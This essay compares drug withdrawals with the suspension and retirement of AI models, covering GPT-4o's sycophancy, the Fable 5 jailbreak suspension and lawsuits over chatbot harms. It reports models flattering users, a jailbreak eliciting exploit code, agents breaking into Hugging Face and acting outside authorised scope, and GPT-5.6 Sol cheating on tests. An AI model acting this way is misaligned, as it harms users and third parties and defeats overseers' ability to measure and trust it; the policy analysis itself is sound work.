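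EBSCO's *Rosiglitazone Associated with Increased Stroke, Heart Failure, and Death Compared to Pioglitazone* gives the published study's rates as 9.1 of these events per 100 person-years on Avandia and 7.42 on pioglitazone, or one extra event for every 60 patients treated for a year. At that rate, 100,000 extra events would take about 6 million person-years of Avandia use.

Heart failure accounted for about half of the difference, and heart attacks for only about a tenth. At pioglitazone's rate of 1.63 heart attacks per 100 person-years, about 98,000 heart attacks would have happened anyway over 6 million person-years. The number of extra heart attacks depends on which relative risk is right.

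| Source of the relative risk | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Extra heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 42 trials, 2007 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 42,000 (3,000 to 96,000) |
| 56 trials, 2010 | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | 27,000 (2,000 to 62,000) |
| Patient records from 33 trials, 2020 | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 17,000 (−8,000 to 50,000) |
| Medicare patients, against pioglitazone, 2010 | 1.06 (0.96–1.18) | 6,000 (−4,000 to 18,000) |

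A negative number means Avandia prevented heart attacks. When the relative risk is close to 1, a small change in it makes a large difference to the toll. Raising it from 1.06 to 1.17, or about 10%, almost triples the number of heart attacks attributed to Avandia. A *BMJ* review by Yoon Loke and colleagues, as summarised by Cardiovascular Business, found 16% more heart attacks with Avandia than with pioglitazone, or about 16,000 extra heart attacks in this calculation.

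If the true relative risk of heart attack is 1, Avandia caused no extra heart attacks, but the difference in heart failure would still amount to about 56,000 cases. Graham's total therefore does not depend on the disputed heart attacks. But confounding could have inflated it. It also covers all use since 1999, and probably only a minority of the 6 million person-years came between Nissen's first analysis and the restriction, because prescriptions fell quickly after May 2007.

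### Estimating what withdrawals prevented

The same arithmetic can estimate the benefit of past withdrawals. In *Quantitative Measurement of the Direct Public Health Impact of Medicines Withdrawals*, Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2024) examined six drugs that left the French, German or British market between 2012 and 2016. For each drug, they counted users in databases of patient records and multiplied that number by the risk of the harm, taken from published studies.

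The estimate that 29 cancers a year were avoided for calcitonin, a nasal spray for bone disease, comes from multiplying 386 British users by a 7.6% risk of cancer. This estimate is too high because 7.6% is the absolute risk, which includes cancers the patients would have developed without the spray. The basic formula excludes those cancers by using RR − 1.

The largest result, 1,464 cases of severe low blood pressure avoided each year among 3,553 French users of the sedative meprobamate, looks wrong for another reason. It would require 41% of users to develop the condition each year. Regulators had acted because of dangerously low blood pressure after overdoses, so 41% is probably the risk among patients who had taken an overdose, not among everyone who took the drug.

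Lane and colleagues checked their British results with a second method that, unlike the first, used relative risks. Most of the figures were similar, but for a cholesterol drug the two estimates of serious bleeding were 28 and 85. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because both methods drew on the same studies, whose quality the researchers had not assessed. With better estimates of risk, regulators could still use the approach to compare measures before choosing one. The researchers left the dangers of replacement drugs and untreated illness for later work.

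### The toll of a mistaken removal

Withdrawing a useful drug can also cause deaths and injuries, and the formula for delay already includes them. If the replacement is more dangerous than the drug, the estimated toll of delay is negative, meaning the delay prevented more deaths and injuries than it caused.

Withdrawing Vioxx may have harmed some patients who switched to diclofenac, an older painkiller. In the Kaiser study, diclofenac had a relative risk of heart attack of 1.60, compared with 1.23 for standard-dose Vioxx. At a baseline of 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, moving 1,000 patients from Vioxx to diclofenac would cause about three extra heart attacks a year. The confidence interval for diclofenac ran from 0.92 to 2.79, so the switch may not have caused any harm.

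When a drug prevents illness, the calculation also has to cover patients who go without treatment after it is withdrawn. Suppose a million people take a drug that cuts their yearly risk of stroke from 2.0% to 1.6%, and a regulator removes it over a false alarm. If 600,000 switch to an equally effective drug and 400,000 take nothing, the removal causes 400,000 × 0.004, or 1,600, extra strokes a year. If the substitute is only half as effective, those who switch have another 1,200 extra strokes a year.

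The nausea treatment doxylamine was mistakenly removed from the American market for 30 years because of a disproved link to birth defects. To estimate the resulting harm, researchers would need to know how many pregnant women went untreated, how many of them fell seriously ill as a result, and what the others took instead. Such estimates can be hard to make even with good records. Blood sugar rose among veterans who stopped taking Avandia without a replacement, but calculating how many heart attacks or cases of kidney damage this caused would require another uncertain estimate.

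Adverse event reports cannot measure the harm caused by withdrawing a useful drug, because nobody files one about a patient who has a stroke that the drug might have prevented.

### Checking a published toll

A reader can test most published tolls with a few questions:

- Does the number count deaths, hospital admissions or all cases, and over how many years?
- Does it cover all use since launch, or only use after a stated date when someone should have acted?
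- Is the comparison with no treatment, or with what patients would probably have taken instead?
- Do the baseline rate and the relative risk come from people like the drug's actual users?
- How many extra events does the total imply per 1,000 users a year, and did any trial find a difference that large?
- What happens to the total at each end of the relative risk's confidence interval? If the lower end is below 1, the toll could be zero.
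- Does the estimate subtract the illness that the drug prevented?
- Who made the estimate, and did they have a stake in a lawsuit, a rival drug or their own earlier warning?

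## Removing a popular AI model on contested evidence

Regulators have decades of experience removing drugs, but nobody has comparable experience removing AI models. Since 2025, companies and one government have cut off access to widely used models, sometimes within days of the first complaint. Most steps in removing a drug have a rough counterpart in removing a model.

| Step in removing a drug | Nearest counterpart for an AI model |
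|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Lawsuits, user complaints and reports of bypassed safeguards |
| The sponsor's trial data | Usage logs and experiments on users, held by the developer |
| Meta-analysis and adjudication | Capability tests and the rules for scoring them |
| Safety reviewers and outside advisers | Government institutes and independent groups that test models |
| The legal test for withdrawal | The AI Act in the EU; no dedicated federal law in the United States |

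### Models taken away from their users

OpenAI often updates and replaces the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made one of them, GPT-4o, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. On Monday, three days after the full release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

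According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the routine tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so the company released it, which it later described as "the wrong call". Users' approval was a surrogate measure, like blood sugar in the Avandia trials, and no test before release measured sycophancy itself.

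OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 because it was launching GPT-5 as a replacement, not because of a danger. Many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who wrote that GPT-4o had helped with "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". By 12 August paying users had the model back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

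On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the model look less popular than it was, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users. If 5 million of ChatGPT's 700 million users were paying, as SiliconANGLE reported in August 2025, 0.1% of all users would be about one paying user in seven. Some business customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, and software developers could still connect their own programs to it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company did not mention harm as a reason, although people were already suing it over deaths and mental breakdowns.

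Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the clearest case of a government removing a model in use. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to selected partners. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut out everyone.

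The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* counts the outage as 19 days.

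### A model held back before release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests.

This decision resembles refusing to approve a drug. Nobody depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet, so OpenAI could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to remove a model people already used. The case is a poor guide to how quickly the company would withdraw a popular model.

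Holding back a release also doesn't prevent all harm, because developers run unreleased models themselves. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American states have since cited the incident in lawsuits, and that Iowa has made a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents.

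### Incident reports without a count of users

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side, traces the suits to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. The eight states that sued in October cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

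As evidence, these lawsuits resemble reports of a drug's side effects, but they have the advantage of transcripts, which record what the model wrote, whereas a doctor's report may not even give the dose. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). But a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI denied responsibility for the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and blamed it at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

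The number of lawsuits cannot show whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, because suicides, like heart attacks, also happen without the suspected cause. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 63,000 of 700 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising the risk by 5% would add about 3,150 deaths a year, and lowering it by 5% would prevent as many. The lawsuits would probably look much the same in either case, because prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits.

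A developer has far more people to study than any drug company. The sample-size formula used earlier for heart attacks gives about 260,000 people in each group for a year to detect a doubling of that suicide rate, and about 71 million to detect a 5% rise. ChatGPT has enough users for either. OpenAI already runs A/B tests, which compare versions of its models on separate groups of users and can work like randomised trials. But the tests it described in 2025 measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a company doesn't usually learn that a user has died. It would also be unethical to give people a version suspected of causing suicides just to measure the effect. Signs of a crisis in conversations would be a more practical outcome to measure, though again only a surrogate.

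### Logs in the developer's hands

Merck's internal analysis of the Alzheimer's trials showed how much a company can know before outsiders do. An AI developer may know even more, because it can store every conversation. The lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, show how hard it can be for outsiders to see those conversations.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 killed eight people. OpenAI did not know about the second account until after the attack, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that staff who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian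 police. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a referral and denies that public relations influenced the decision.

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that its release could harm the police investigation. The provincial government and the school district objected that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. OpenAI told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That may be true and relevant, but nobody outside the case can judge it without knowing what the other messages contain.

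The evidence from Vioxx and Avandia supports giving independent researchers access to such logs, with protection for users' privacy. It also supports making developers disclose their own analyses of harm, which the American disclosure law of 2007 does not require of drug companies. Developers should also keep the logs long enough to detect harms that appear slowly. Anthropic made customers accept 30 days of data retention with Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. That may be enough to catch an attack, but it is too short to detect a harm that takes 18 months to appear, as the excess of heart attacks did in Vioxx's last trial.

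### How a scoring rule can decide the result

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR had three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated in some attempts, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the work.

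| How the cheating attempts count | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend only on the scoring rule. No rule is obviously right, because a model that cheats may be unable to do the task or may have found an easier way to score, and its willingness to cheat could be a danger in itself. METR does not consider the June figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

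Adjudicators had a similar influence in the main trial of Tavneos, where reclassifying five patients reversed the result. As in a drug trial, the testers should fix the scoring rule before they see the results, and people who don't know which model they are judging should rule on doubtful attempts. If the rule is still in dispute, publishing the results under every version lets readers see how much they depend on it. A time horizon measures what a model can do, not how much harm it causes, so even an undisputed value could not justify a removal by itself.

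Jailbreaks have no agreed scale of severity, just as the FDA in 2006 had no agreed criteria for acting on a drug's risks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria are reasonable, but companies that sell AI models should not have the final say on which flaws in those models count as severe.

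### Legal powers to remove a model

The European Union has the nearest equivalent to a drug regulator's power of removal. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can first demand documents and test the model itself or have independent experts test it. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have used this power to remove a model yet, so it is unclear how much evidence it would require.

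The United States removed Fable 5 under export-control law, which Congress did not write for this purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law novel. The Commerce Department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill to extend the controls to remote access was still before Congress. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that the order did not specify which controlled goods the models were supposed to help people develop. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

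The FDA's procedure let Amgen ask for a hearing over Tavneos and keep selling it in the meantime, but Anthropic received its order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and had to comply at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had provided only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

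Lawsuits can also put pressure on AI developers, as they did on drug companies. But in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would rule out the kind of defective-product claims that drug companies faced. If courts agree, developers will face less legal risk from keeping a harmful model in use than Merck did from keeping Vioxx on sale.

### How certain to be before suspending a model

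Most drugs do not recover from a removal, even if the alarm was false, whereas a developer can switch a model back on in a day. This difference changes how much evidence a suspension needs. Let $b$ be the benefit users lose for each year without the product if the alarm is false, and $h$ the net harm a suspension avoids per year if the alarm is true. Let $T$ be the time needed to settle the question, and $L$ the time users go without the product after a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, suspending at once is better than waiting for the answer when

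$$p>\frac{bL}{bL+hT}$$

For the invented painkiller, $b$ is equivalent to 1,000 heart attacks a year and $h$ to 4,000. Suppose a study takes one year. If patients get the drug back as soon as the study clears it, $L$ is also one year and the threshold is 20%, as before. If doctors avoid the drug for ten years after a false alarm, the threshold rises to 10,000/14,000, or 71%.

Avandia was close to the ten-year case, but for Fable 5, $T$ and $L$ were both under three weeks. A government can therefore justify suspending a model on weaker evidence than it would need to remove one permanently, as long as someone must finish the investigation by a fixed date. Without a deadline, a suspension could drag on like the repeated reviews of Mediator, except that the delay would hurt users if the alarm were false.

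The threshold still has to be met, and the public evidence against Fable 5 was weak. Anthropic tested other models on the same task, including several less capable ones. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If that is right, an attacker could have used another model, so the suspension prevented almost no harm. In that case $h$ was close to zero, and even certainty about the jailbreak would not have justified the suspension.

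Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so removing models for this reason would halt nearly all new releases. The EMA had defended its delay over Avandia in much the same way. The argument is sound for narrow jailbreaks, because if testers find them in safe and dangerous models alike, finding one hardly changes $p$. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and these are its own tests. Before the release, government institutes and private groups had also spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards and found no way to bypass them broadly. The government has not published its evidence and may have had other reasons for concern.

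A false alarm would have done real harm. Anthropic said the order had shut down a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that American allies had lost tools for their cyber defences. But Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards during the suspension. A new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, so the extra safety has inconvenienced users since the model came back.

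The benefits of a model are as hard to measure as its harms. The user quoted earlier credited GPT-4o with help through depression, but the plaintiffs suing OpenAI call the same kind of attachment dependence. A developer that removes such a model should at least give notice. Veterans who stopped taking Avandia without a replacement had worse blood sugar, and Britain is giving avacopan patients six months to switch. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users no time to switch in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026.

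### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Developers can switch off only hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model indefinitely. Withdrawing such a model from official sites would mostly affect law-abiding users, since people who wanted it for attacks would keep their copies. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. To stop a dangerous model of this kind, people would have to find the evidence before its release, when only the developer and its chosen testers can study it.

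A drug's active ingredient stays the same while it is on sale, but a model can change under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The Fable 5 that returned in July also differed from the one the government had removed. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the new safeguards passed so many tasks to an older model. Nobody has verified those results. Because a model can change, researchers who study harm need to know which version each person used and when. Developers would have to keep old versions available for testing, just as the researchers who reanalysed Avandia's trials recommended keeping the data and code for years.

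The person harmed by a drug is usually the patient who took it, so a warning can help that person decide whether to take it. The people killed in Tumbler Ridge and the owners of computers that a hacker attacks never chose to use the model, and a warning to its users does not protect them. Limiting access makes more sense, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. But checks on users have to be hard to evade. Van Rootselaar got around an account ban by opening another account. The benefit-risk balance also has to include non-users, who gain little from the model and cannot consent to its risks.

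Models are also replaced much faster than drugs. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months and GPT-5 for about six, while Anthropic released an improved Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after Fable 5 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). A lag of six years, or even the three years typical for drugs launched since 1960, would outlast several generations of models. The families suing over GPT-4o were still in court in December 2026, almost ten months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

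By the time anyone proves that a model caused harm, it may be more useful to ask whether its successors share the fault. French regulators faced the same question with the drug Mediator, which they left on sale for 12 years after suspending its two close relatives. A developer may have trained a new model with the same methods as its predecessor and made it sycophantic too, or may have fixed the problem. Testing each new model for the harms suspected in the last one would take far less time than waiting for another set of lawsuits.
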